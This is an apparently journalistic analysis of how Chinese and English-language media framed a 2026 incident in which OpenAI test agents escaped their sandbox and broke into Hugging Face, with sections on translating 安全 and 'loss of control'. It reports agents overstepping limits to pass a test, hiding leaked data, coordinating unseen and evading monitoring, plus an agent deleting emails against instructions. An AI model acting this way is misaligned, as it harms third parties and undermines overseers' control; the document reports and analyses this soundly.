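English-language columnists use these words for Chinese systems too. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that an OpenAI agent "broke out" of its test environment, then uses the phrase "escaping containment" when discussing a Chinese model.

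"Loss of control" appears in policy papers and technical reports, and aviation specialists use it for aircraft. Because it is a noun phrase, a writer can use it, much like 失控, without saying who lost control. The verb phrase "lost control of" sounds more accusatory because the writer has to say who did.

"Misalignment" names a possible cause, whereas the other words describe an event. AI researchers use it for the opposite of alignment, and mechanics use it for wheels. A model can leave a sandbox without being misaligned, for example because a tester asked it to, and a misaligned model may never leave. Calling an incident misalignment places the fault in the model, and so indirectly in the company that trained it, which helps explain why Anthropic preferred to call its incidents mainly a harness and operational failure. The Chinese for alignment is 对齐 (duìqí), literally "line up". Office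 workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, so it sounds even less alarming than the English.

### Do only English writers treat agents as people?

Chinese writers can also turn AI agents into characters, as many English headlines do with the word "rogue". The ministry's article opens with an invented first-person quote from the model: "Task first. Rules? Those are just there to be gotten around." It then calls the model a 考生 (kǎoshēng), a candidate sitting an exam, whose performance surprised everyone. It describes each of the three stages of the attack with a word for independent action: 自发 ("spontaneously") for finding the flaw, 自主 ("autonomously") for choosing the target and 自行 ("by itself") for the break-in.

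Unlike the ministry, TC260 wasn't writing for the general public, yet its framework goes further. It describes agents that set out to complete a legitimate task and spontaneously form a 意图 (yìtú, "intention") to carry out a cyberattack. A cautious writer would avoid prejudging whether an AI system can have intentions.

English examples are also common. ChinaTalk, a newsletter for readers who follow AI policy closely, calls OpenAI's agents "desperate" and writes that they "conspired to keep humans in the dark", so the habit isn't confined to tabloids.

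The ministry puts quotation marks around 失控出逃, 越狱, 自作主张 and 考生, which signals that they aren't quite literal, but its invented speech probably has a stronger effect than the punctuation. Within a few paragraphs, the ministry also casts the AI as both a disobedient junior (an examinee who acts without permission) and an outlaw (a prison-breaker). These few texts refute the claim that only English anthropomorphises AI, but showing which language does it more often would take a count across many articles, sorted by type of outlet.

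### Safety, security and 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) can mean either "safety" or "security", as in 食品安全 (food safety), 国家安全 (national security) and 安全带 (seat belt). English writers have to choose between the two words, and "safety" is mostly about accidents while "security" is mostly about enemies. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident from OpenAI's point of view and an attack from Hugging Face's, so 安全 fits it fairly well.

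The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators have disagreed over which to use. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long essay about Anthropic. In one passage the author calls for a distinction between real 安全 threats and mere technological competition, then complains that the United States has labelled cheaper and more open Chinese models 安全 threats and that Anthropic has dressed up commercial competition as a 安全 issue. Sinocism translated the word as "security" in all three places, and ChinaTalk changed it to "safety".

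ChinaTalk gave two reasons for preferring "safety". The author goes on to say that an American company with the power to write the rules will always put its competitors on the "unsafe" side of the line, and "unsafe" contrasts better with "safety". ChinaTalk also thinks the passage is meant to contribute to the Western debate on AI safety. A reply under the article, presumably from Sinocism, accepted the correction.

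The passage is a familiar complaint about American restrictions on Chinese technology if the word is translated as "security", but if it is translated as "safety", a state outlet is telling Western AI researchers that they don't get to define their own subject. ChinaTalk is probably right to prefer "safety" in the sentence on Anthropic, which often talks about safety. Its case is weaker for the sentence on the American government, which usually defends such restrictions on grounds of national security. The Chinese word has both meanings, so the author could move from one complaint to the other without changing it, and neither English translation can reproduce that.

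Some translators use both "safety" and "security". The ministry asked readers to think seriously about AI's 安全问题 ("安全 problems"), and Sinocism translated this as "the safety and security of artificial intelligence". This translation is accurate but less pointed, and it can leave an English reader unsure which one the ministry meant.

### The paired headings of Framework 3.0

TC260 published its framework in Chinese and English, so readers can see how a Chinese official body translates its own terms. 安全 appears twice on the title page, translated as "Safety" in the framework's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. In the headings below, the committee uses "safety" throughout.

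| Chinese heading | Closer rendering | TC260's English |
|---|---|---|
| 包容审慎、确保安全 | Tolerance and prudence; ensure 安全 | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety |
| 可信应用、防范失控 | Trustworthy application; guard against loss of control | Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| 开放合作、共治共享 | Openness and cooperation; joint governance and sharing | Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits |
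| 人工智能内生安全风险 | 安全 risks that arise within AI | Inherent safety risks of AI |
| 人工智能衍生安全风险 | 安全 risks derived from AI | Secondary safety risks from AI |
| 衍生安全风险的应对措施 | Measures against derived 安全 risks | Safeguards against derivative safety risks |

The English heading about loss of control is close to the Chinese. 防范 (fángfàn) means to be on guard against something, so "preventing" is slightly stronger, but an English-speaking AI researcher would recognise the concern at once. In the other two principles, the translators turned loosely paired phrases into means and ends. The Chinese lists tolerance and prudence alongside 安全 (ānquán, "safety" or "security"), while the English presents them as a way of achieving it.

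TC260 translates 衍生 (yǎnshēng), which means "derived", as "derivative" in one heading but "secondary" in another. An English reader can easily take "secondary" to mean less important, but the Chinese text uses 衍生 for the serious risk that AI breaks away from human control.

"Safety" also covers issues that English speakers would normally class as trade or national security. Under "Inherent safety risks of AI", the Chinese text lists countries using export controls to cut others off from chips and software, so an American official looking for common ground on safety would find a complaint about American policy.

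### Is Chinese "AI safety" converging with the Western idea?

People who study Chinese AI policy disagree about how much this matters. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the vague official term 人工智能安全 ("AI 安全") has begun to cover international concerns, including existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer saw a "surprising consensus" in a December 2024 pledge, signed by 17 Chinese AI companies, that included safeguards against catastrophic risks.

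In *How China Sees AI Safety*, written in 2025 for the China Media Project, a research group, Alex Colville questioned what the signatories understood by "AI safety and security", the phrase used in the pledge's English version. He found an answer in standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released a few months after the pledge. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards.

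Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work instead. The third recommended some but also praised the government.

Colville and Sheehan can both be right, because Sheehan describes meanings that officials have added to 安全 and Colville describes meanings the word already had. Colville's chatbot test is small and mainly confirms that Chinese models censor political topics, which Sheehan and Clark could accept without changing their view. The test doesn't show whether the companies that make those models worry about agents leaving a sandbox.

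Framework 3.0 has since strengthened Sheehan's case, at least on loss of control. TC260 names agents' 失控 as a prominent risk and describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. But it still lists illegal content as a risk too. A Chinese official who proposes cooperation on AI 安全 may be thinking of escaped agents, chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan, or both. An English-language reporter who writes "AI safety" has usually chosen one of these meanings.

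### Self-improvement under other names

Differences in vocabulary can also hide what labs are doing. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself without human help, then uses its greater ability to improve itself again. Some researchers consider this the most likely way for people to lose control of AI permanently. Leaders of American labs discuss it openly. Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese labs do similar work and that outsiders overlook it because the labs call it something else.

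Her main example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 it described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute called this a 自进化闭环 ("self-evolving closed loop"). It presented the research in terms of 能动性 (néngdòngxìng, roughly the capacity to act on one's own initiative) and the government's targets for AI adoption. In February 2026 the company MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organisation used 递归自我改进, the direct translation of "recursive self-improvement".

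Qian doesn't think they are hiding anything. Automating programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about the future of AI, and American terminology won't help a Chinese lab win support at home. Many Chinese scientists also expect an AI system to improve by acting in the physical world through robots, which would be much slower than a program rewriting its own code.

Her argument is convincing as a warning to analysts who search for keywords. But MiniMax's example falls short of the strict definition, because people still decide what to build when an AI writes 80 percent of a company's code. English terms are also inconsistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" used for very different ambitions. "Self-evolving" is therefore not just a Chinese label, and a search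 for "recursive self-improvement" would miss plenty of Western research too.

Chinese officials have adopted their own term. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of 自我递归提升, "recursive self-enhancement", and that its speed and direction may go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The term expresses the same idea as 递归自我改进, but a search for that exact phrase wouldn't find it.

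### Did both leaders choose "super intelligence"?

The September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping led to a disagreement over what to call the technology. According to a White House fact sheet, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Trump already preferred the term and had used it at the United Nations earlier that month (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump himself had also said that Xi agreed to the change, Webindia123 reported on 25 September (*Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI*, 2026).

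The Chinese account doesn't support it. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight points of consensus from the visit, contains no agreement about names and uses 人工智能, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' English texts, which are almost identical apart from the term they use. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

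When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the difference, its spokesperson answered that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's English report, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Chinese version, which Zhao (2026) reported for CCTV in *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应*, uses the phrase 尊重美方的提法. A 提法 (tífǎ) is a way of putting something, and the phrase explicitly attributes it to the American side. The spokesperson added that the parties could talk further and "seek consensus", which suggests that the presidents had not already reached one.

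Xi may have said something polite that Trump took for agreement, and the ministry avoided contradicting Trump. But there is no Chinese confirmation that Xi preferred the term, and the Chinese government didn't adopt it. American reporters were fairly careful about this. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributes the agreement on the name to the White House, and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) keeps "AI" in its headline.

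Chinese readers could still come across the American version. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), from the Russian agency's Chinese service, translated the White House's term as 超级智能. It also reported Xi's remarks to Trump about control, using the word 管控 (guǎnkòng), which combines "manage" and "control". Chinese officials also use this word for borders and disputes, and it suggests an authority that supervises something continuously. The usual English translation, "human control", loses that administrative sense.

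The new name could cause practical confusion. AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence", and 超级智能 in Chinese, for a system far more capable than any human. In that sense, an "SI incident" would be an extraordinary emergency, while a 人工智能事件 ("AI incident") could be a chatbot leaking customer data. As Stan points out, the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, so officials can judge only from the name how serious a problem must be to justify a call.

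## How Chinese outlets told the Hugging Face story

China hardly featured in early Chinese reports on the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July 2026, before the public knew whose agents were responsible, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan presented the break-in as science fiction come true in *一个周末，AI黑掉了AI！这剧情太科幻了* ("One weekend, AI hacked AI! This plot is too sci-fi"). Neither the headline nor the summary mentions a country. An AI system had carried out the intrusion, other AI had spotted it, and commercial models had refused to help investigators read the logs. Hugging Face then switched to a model that Xinzhiyuan described only as open-source.

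News of OpenAI's admission reached Beijing on 22 July. At 10:18 that morning, the financial news site Wallstreetcn published Long Yue's *震惊硅谷！OpenAI模型“失控越狱”，入侵HuggingFace“抄答案”，智谱GLM 5.2临危救场*. The headline ends with the open-source model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad), saving the day. The verb, 救场 (jiùchǎng), is a theatre term for stepping in when a performance is about to fail.

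Xinhua reported the admission that afternoon but did not say that a Chinese model had rescued Hugging Face. Its San Francisco correspondent wrote that Hugging Face had run GLM-5.2 on its own machines for forensic analysis, which kept the attacker's data inside the company. Someone who read only this report would have learned that a Chinese model was involved, but probably wouldn't have thought that was the main point.

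### How an analysis tool became a rescuer

At 20:10 the same day, *Global Times* ran a column headlined "Unprecedented AI loss-of-control accident! Chinese side saves the day". The columnist, who writes as 耿直哥 (roughly "Brother Blunt"), began by describing Americans as horrified to see the plot of *The Terminator* come true, then wrote that Hugging Face thought of China's models at the critical moment and defused the intrusion with GLM-5.2's help.

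The columnist called the model "the Chinese side" (中方, zhōngfāng), the term Chinese diplomats use for their own government. The term is odd here because Hugging Face ran the model by itself, apparently without anyone in China doing anything. But it suited the columnist's argument against an OpenAI executive, who had recently warned that China's increasingly powerful open models would let the technology get out of control. In this case, a closed American model had got out of control first. The columnist also accused OpenAI, fairly, of using its statement to advertise.

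China Economic Net repeated several of these sentences almost word for word the next day. It added two facts unrelated to the break-in: daily use of GLM-5.2 had grown 27-fold in the model's first week, and Zhipu was building a large data centre with Chinese chips.

Xinhua also used the theatre term that evening, in *新闻分析丨美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026) ("How a Chinese model 'saved the day'"), which describes GLM-5.2 as finally defusing the crisis. The rest of the article is more sober. It explained that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the test, and quoted Zhang Yue, a computer scientist at Shandong University, on the value of a more varied AI ecosystem. A few paragraphs below the praise, it also quoted an Oxford researcher who warned that users can remove a model's safety features once it is public, which is the standard objection to open-weight models such as GLM-5.2.

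Three days later the agency published a commentary based on the episode, *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道* (2026) ("AI safety governance seen from one 'rescue'"), which the *People's Daily* site Haiwainet also carried. ChinaTalk reports that state-led accounts on Weibo promoted the hashtag "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". Anquan Neican, which ChinaTalk describes as a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that "Chinese models are better than American ones at cyber defense."

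The incident didn't test that conclusion, because the American services blocked Hugging Face's requests and nobody found out how well their models would have read the logs. The blocks are evidence about the companies' filters, and American models had just shown plenty of hacking ability on the attacking side.

### What GLM-5.2 did, and when

Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack log, reconstruct the timeline, find out what the intruder had touched and separate real attack steps from decoys. Guancha's *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026) quotes the company's statement that this investigation took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face lists more ordinary measures for shutting the intruder out: it revoked and replaced credentials, tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters and improved its alerts.

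Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and was "able to contain it very quickly using this model". Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who writes about AI, went through OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation and wrote that he had seen no evidence of "any significant real-time defense" by open-source models. ChinaTalk quotes both men and sides with Patel.

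The two statements can be reconciled. Security staff use "contain" for the whole job of getting an intruder out and keeping it out, and they can't revoke a stolen key until they know it was stolen. If GLM-5.2 helped to identify the stolen keys, Jernite's sentence is defensible, but it doesn't mean that the model stopped an attack in progress. The attack ended on 13 July, so the time of Hugging Face's first query to GLM-5.2 would largely settle that question, but Xinhua, *Global Times* and Guancha don't report it.

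The quick analysis may also have been incomplete. According to Phoenix Tech's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), which relays Hugging Face's later technical timeline, the early automated analysis found only about a quarter of the leaked data. Researchers found the rest by working out how the agents had disguised it. Phoenix Tech doesn't name the model used for the early analysis, so it may not have been GLM-5.2.

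Chinese outlets weren't the first to describe the investigation as a defence. A Fortune (2026) headline of 20 July, two days before the *Global Times* column, said Hugging Face had used Chinese AI to "fend off" the attack. In India, NDTV's *AI Is Now Fighting AI And China May Have An Edge* said another AI had "stepped in to stop it". Some coverage at the time was worded more carefully, such as that of TechNode (2026), an English-language site on Chinese technology.

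| Date | Outlet | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Fortune | Helped "fend off" the attack (headline) |
| 22 July, 10:18 | Long | Saved the day (headline); traced the attack (text) |
| 22 July, 15:58 | Xinhua, report | Forensic analysis |
| 22 July, 20:10 | *Global Times* | Helped defuse the intrusion |
| 23 July | TechNode | "Helped investigate" (headline) |
| 23 July, 21:37 | Xinhua, analysis | Finally defused the crisis |
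| 25 July | Guancha | Saved the day (headline); forensic analysis (text) |

Long and Guancha put the rescue in their headlines and the forensic work in the text, so readers who opened the article got a better account than those who saw only the headline. *Global Times* and Xinhua's analysis made the stronger claim in the text itself.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, used the American version of the claim to argue against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Chinese patriots and critics of American safety filters therefore both had an interest in making GLM-5.2's role seem as large as possible.

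GLM-5.2 could help Hugging Face investigate because Hugging Face was able to run it locally, without any provider's filter. A capable American open-weight model would have had the same advantage. Hugging Face's familiarity with GLM-5.2 partly explains why the model it used was Chinese. It already knew the model well, and in June had paid for six hours of free worldwide access to it, according to Synced's *GLM-5.2全球免费6小时，马斯克点赞，HuggingFace掏钱* (2026).

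The Chinese models' role became more awkward in September, when *Science and Technology Daily* reported that OpenAI's agents had asked DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen during the attack to assess their exploit and judge whether it would satisfy the test. The newspaper cited *The New York Times* and a report by researchers at the American company Parse. Chinese open models were therefore useful to the intruders as well as the investigators, as one would expect of tools that anyone can download. The newspaper mentioned the Chinese models in its headline, with "help" in quotation marks, although the agents had also tried to contact American ones.

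### The security ministry's warning

The Ministry of State Security (2026) published its public warning on 5 August. The opening, with the invented speech by a disobedient model, reads like a thriller, but the rest reads more like a leaflet.

The ministry described three dangers. Closed models are "black boxes" that people can use but can't supervise. AI attacks have no fixed pattern, so they evade ordinary defences. And a model that reasons well enough may get around any rule to finish its task, which would be disastrous in government, finance or energy. The ministry told citizens not to use foreign AI tools of unknown origin casually, enter identity or bank card numbers into AI tools, or give these tools full access to their devices. It also told them to rely on official announcements about policy and public safety, and told people who work with secrets to keep those secrets out of AI tools.

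Most of this advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented the incident that prompted it, because no member of the public had been careless. The advice on limiting permissions is the most relevant to the actual failure, but OpenAI's staff needed it more than the public did.

The black-box argument has a similar problem. OpenAI owned the model, ran the test and held the logs, but its staff still failed to act on the warnings they had, and an open model would not have changed that. The argument is stronger when applied to outsiders. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had broken in, and a regulator or customer would not have known either.

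The ministry also made two mistakes. It wrote that "the testing party" (测试方), which literally refers to OpenAI, had turned to a Chinese model, but Hugging Face had done so. It also named only GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had already mentioned the unreleased model that powered nearly all the agents. A reader of the warning would think a product anyone can buy was responsible.

The first mistake may come from Long's article for Wallstreetcn, published two weeks earlier, which also says the model 失控出逃 (got out of control and fled). The article calls the next part "more dramatic", says "mainstream American AI models" could not handle "malicious payloads", and ends with a switch to a Chinese open-source model to "complete the tracing analysis". The ministry's sentence has the same elements in the same order, several in identical words. The ministry wrote "the testing party" where Long wrote "Hugging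 Face", and left out Zhipu's name. The ministry, an intelligence agency, seems to have taken its phrasing from a commercial website, though both could have drawn on a third text.

### The specialists' readings

*Science and Technology Daily* also put the rescue in the headline of its first long article on the story, on 24 July. In the article, two specialists explain the attack. Huang Wenhong works at a research institute under the industry ministry, and Wang Liejun works at the security company Qi An Xin.

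Huang attributed the model's behavior to its task. The model had no conscious wish to exceed its authority, Huang said, but it had the ability, and trying to complete the test gave it a motive. METR's investigators reached a similar conclusion a month later. Huang wanted every agent treated as a potential insider threat, with limited permissions, full monitoring, and automatic isolation when something looks wrong. Huang also complained that the American filters refuse everyone alike, when a better filter would determine who is asking and why. Because no such filter was available, Huang said, security teams needed a strong model they could run themselves.

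Zhou Hongyi of 360 reached similar conclusions in two commentaries that ChinaTalk translates. He was struck by the agents' persistence: an agent "only needs to never get tired", because it can fail ten thousand times with little consequence and needs only one success. He therefore wants hard limits on running time, computing power, permissions and network access. He also said that the biggest lesson for China was "not simply that domestic models beat American ones". He argued that companies in finance, healthcare and security need models they can deploy locally and control, along with a separate security agent to monitor the agent doing the work.

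Zhou's remedy is also a sales pitch, and he had made a version of it before the incident. On 8 July *Economic Daily* quoted him saying at a conference he chairs that China must have its own independently controlled AI for finding software flaws. He wants China to be self-reliant and could have claimed GLM-5.2 as a national victory, but he didn't, which makes his technical reading more credible. He also asked for accounts of AI incidents to distinguish confirmed fact from speculation, which was especially necessary for the claim of a rescue.

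By the end of August, the science ministry's newspaper had dropped the rescue from its coverage. In *今日视点丨AI智能体入侵“抱抱脸”事件调查报告提示，人工智能发展应敲响安防警钟* (2026), Zhang Jiaxin summarised the OpenAI and METR reports, drawing also on *The Washington Post*, *Wired* and The Verge, and did not mention a Chinese model. Zhang focused on agents that cooperate and on the weakness of safeguards designed for one model at a time. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed outlet gave such prominence to a story with little connection to China, and noted that Zhang proposed no policy.

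| Speaker | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* | American AI attacks, as in a film | A cheating model; rigid American filters | OpenAI is saving face | Learn openness from China |
| Xinhua, analysis | Unknown risks in advanced models | Relaxed safeguards | Little blame; praise for the Chinese model | More varied AI, stronger defences |
| State security ministry | AI acts without orders | Closed models; AI that reasons around rules | The model is disobedient | Careful users, wary of foreign tools |
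| Huang | Attacks faster than people can follow | Ability beyond the limits set for it | The model has no malice | Monitoring, few permissions, automatic isolation |
| Zhou | Agents that never tire | Failed attempts are cheap | National boasting misses the point | Hard limits, local models, a security agent |
| Zhang | Agents cooperate in secret | Safeguards built for single models | OpenAI missed early signals | Earlier detection, faster response |

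The remedies in the last column vary the most, and each suits the person or body proposing it. The intelligence agency recommends caution about foreign tools, and the security entrepreneur recommends security. *Legal Daily*, a newspaper for the legal profession, called legislation urgent because no country yet had rules for agents that escape and attack on their own. Fang Yue's *AI 智能体失控风险* (2026), published in *Economic Observer*, treated the summer's incidents as a problem of technical defects and an unbalanced industry, and called for governance in several layers.

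Not everyone accepted that AI had got out of control in any deep sense. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told *China Newsweek* that people overestimate the risk and that AI is still a tool. He did see the challenge growing as agents move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. *Science and Technology Daily* published a short explainer video in which an expert answered the question "Will AI really rebel?" Phoenix Tech wrote that the incident was not a case of AI throwing off control to do evil.

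Some commercial outlets chose a more frightening version of the story. On 9 August, Zimubang announced that humanity's greatest fear had come true because AIs had set up a group chat to plot something big. Xinzhiyuan's *突发：OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026) led with agents that called themselves a "swarm". Neither headline used a China angle to attract readers.

### An earlier case without a flag

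Six months earlier, an American agent had done damage in China, and the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost could have made that a national story. *Deleting Database and Emails*, a contributor article in TMTPost, covers two accidents from early 2026. In one, the agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told it to change nothing without permission, but it lost that instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation to save space. Yue had to stop the process at the computer.

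In the other, a Chinese developer named Qu Jiangfeng asked Google's Antigravity to delete some unneeded folders. The command broke at a space in the path, and Windows wiped the entire drive, including years of Qu's code.

The contributor mentions that Antigravity is a Google product but draws no conclusion from this. The contributor sees the problem as unsafe products and blames an industry that values efficiency above safety checks. The contributor suggests that agents display the exact path before deleting anything, use a recycle bin and wait for a person to approve risky steps. Huang and Zhou would probably agree with all of this.

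One contributed article can't represent Chinese coverage before July, but it suggests that an American culprit and a Chinese victim aren't enough to produce a patriotic story. The Hugging Face case also had a Chinese hero and an American company that had just been embarrassed internationally.

### Orders or sales?

Propaganda officials may have asked for the patriotic angle, or editors may have chosen it because it attracts readers. ChinaTalk leans towards the second explanation and points out that Chinese media know "nationalism sells".

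The order of publication in July supports ChinaTalk. Of the Chinese headlines above, the first to mention a rescue came from a commercial financial site, about ten hours before *Global Times* and a day and a half before Xinhua's analysis. *Fortune* mentioned the Chinese defender even earlier. Xinhua's first report doesn't include this angle, though it would have been the obvious place for it if officials had wanted it from the start. Investors also had a reason to care. Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong, and its shares rose 16 percent on the day it released GLM-5.2, as TMTPost's *智谱开源GLM-5.2国产算力全面适配，大涨16%* reports.

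The best evidence of central distribution comes from August. CCTV News' *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) ("Beware of AI 'acting on its own'!") reproduces the ministry's warning under a new headline. A Beijing portal had it by 07:27 on the day of publication, a Shaanxi portal by 09:01 and Chongqing's official news site by 11:50. China.com.cn ran the same headline that day. Most of the text is about being careful with AI. Only one sentence mentions the Chinese model, and it doesn't name it.

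Officials still seem likely to have encouraged the story later. State-led accounts promoted the hashtags, and Xinhua wouldn't devote a governance commentary to a rescue that its leaders found unhelpful. Openness is also established Chinese AI policy, so an editor could assume that praising a Chinese open model was safe without asking anyone. I think the story began as sales promotion and gained official approval soon after, though a handful of articles can't prove it.

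The most direct evidence would be a leaked propaganda notice from 21 to 24 July with instructions on the angle to take, not just on which reports to reprint. Weibo's records would show whether the hashtags rose through users' clicks or because its editors placed them. If censors deleted comments that shared Patel's doubts about the rescue, that would show somebody was protecting the story. Zhou's refusal to boast and Liu's scepticism both stayed online, which suggests that any such protection was loose.

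Editors can choose the same headline whether they are guessing what the party would like or what readers would like. Cases where the two guesses differ are the most informative, such as a story about American AI that would attract many readers but comes in a week when Beijing wants good relations with Washington.

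## How English-language outlets told the Hugging Face story

In July 2026 several English-language outlets reported that OpenAI had said its AI "went rogue". The first sentence of Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), in the version that Pakistan's *Express Tribune* printed, attributes the phrase to the company, as does Fatimah's article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, also attribute the claim to OpenAI. The four articles quote company phrases such as "unprecedented cyber incident", but none quotes OpenAI using the word "rogue", so journalists seem to have supplied it themselves.

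Three of these stories also leave out that OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test, though the original Reuters text may have been longer than the reprint. The AP story mentions it, as does Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), which appeared on 21 July without "rogue" in the headline. Deutsche Welle reported that a model had escaped from a "tightly controlled digital testing ground", which gave readers little reason to suspect that people had deliberately made the test riskier.

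Writers with more time or space paid more attention to OpenAI. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) and *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* by the computer scientist Cal Newport, the most sceptical of these writers, all discuss how OpenAI ran the test. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, is about policy. *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia by The Star, is about the danger to humanity.

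| Piece | Headline | First paragraph | Cause | Outside voices | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | OpenAI models "go rogue" | Agent "went rogue" and set off a hack | Models that exploit flaws their makers missed | Two security specialists, one congressman | Compulsory testing and disclosure; international cooperation |
| Fatimah, Deutsche Welle | OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup | Models "went rogue" | Models trying to meet a test goal | None | Joint investigation by the two companies |
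| Scientific American, news | OpenAI admits its agent went rogue | Agent "went rogue" | A badly specified goal | Philip Torr, Oxford | Independent safety research |
| Scientific American, analysis | The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack | Agent pursued a benchmark "so aggressively" that it escaped | Weak isolation and monitoring of stronger models | Four specialists | Cut tests off from the internet; monitor; publish details |
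| Booth, TIME | How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model | Models attacked a real company during a test | Gaps in containment and monitoring | Several specialists, an OpenAI employee | Disclosure, stronger containment, live monitoring |
| Bailey, AEI | An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox | The event shows how powerful AI is becoming | An agent that worked around limits it understood | None named | Reporting standards; better American open models |
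| The Star (New York Times) | When AI goes rogue | The writer meets Nate Soares, who warns of extinction | The unsolved alignment problem | Soares | Global agreement to slow AI development |
| Newport | Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue? | A test "went awry" | OpenAI's sloppiness | None; cites the *Financial Times* | More careful testing |

The two *Scientific American* articles came out on the same day. The news story reported that the agent "ran amok", then quoted Torr saying that the model "wasn't malicious". In the analysis, the security professor Alan Woodward asked, "Was this really running amok?" and answered no. Readers who saw only the news story's headline would have missed this objection to the magazine's wording.

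### Four frames and the remedies they suggest

The most vivid stories were about a machine that rebels. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the summary "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an AP feature (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), reported that 22 July had become known as "Skynet Day", after the computer network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. It also compared the escape to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors work out how to open a door. *Global Times* also used *The Terminator* to open its column.

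Writers who use this frame define the problem as a machine with a will of its own, and the cause as its learning something its makers didn't expect. They blame human arrogance and offer almost no remedy. Kellman and Bahr concede halfway through that Skynet "is not at hand", then turn to Israel's use of AI in choosing targets and to whether machines should be able to kill without human approval. These issues are serious, but discussing them doesn't help anyone decide how a company should run a software test.

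Other writers thought OpenAI had tested carelessly. Newport relied on a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI trained its models aggressively to catch up with Anthropic, despite a warning about a "breakaway hacking incident". In *Scientific American*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have "air-gapped" the test (physically disconnected it from other networks). Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a system the company did not monitor by default.

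These remedies are mostly engineering, and OpenAI could adopt them without a new law. Booth still saw a case for legislation in the incident, because no law had required OpenAI to disclose it. His article was less careful about Anthropic. It cites Mythos Preview's message to a researcher in a park as another containment failure, without mentioning that the model was following an instruction to escape.

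In the cybersecurity frame, it matters less whether the attacker was a person or a program. Axios described the agent as escalating privileges and moving laterally, terms a specialist might use for any intruder. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Reuters that his company's own agents already got similar results without needing the latest models. If he is right, restricting a few leading laboratories won't achieve much, and everyone else needs better defences. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wanted defenders to have access to nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes". Soon afterwards the chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. The newsletter Platformer, in *A big week for AI denialism*, regarded the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

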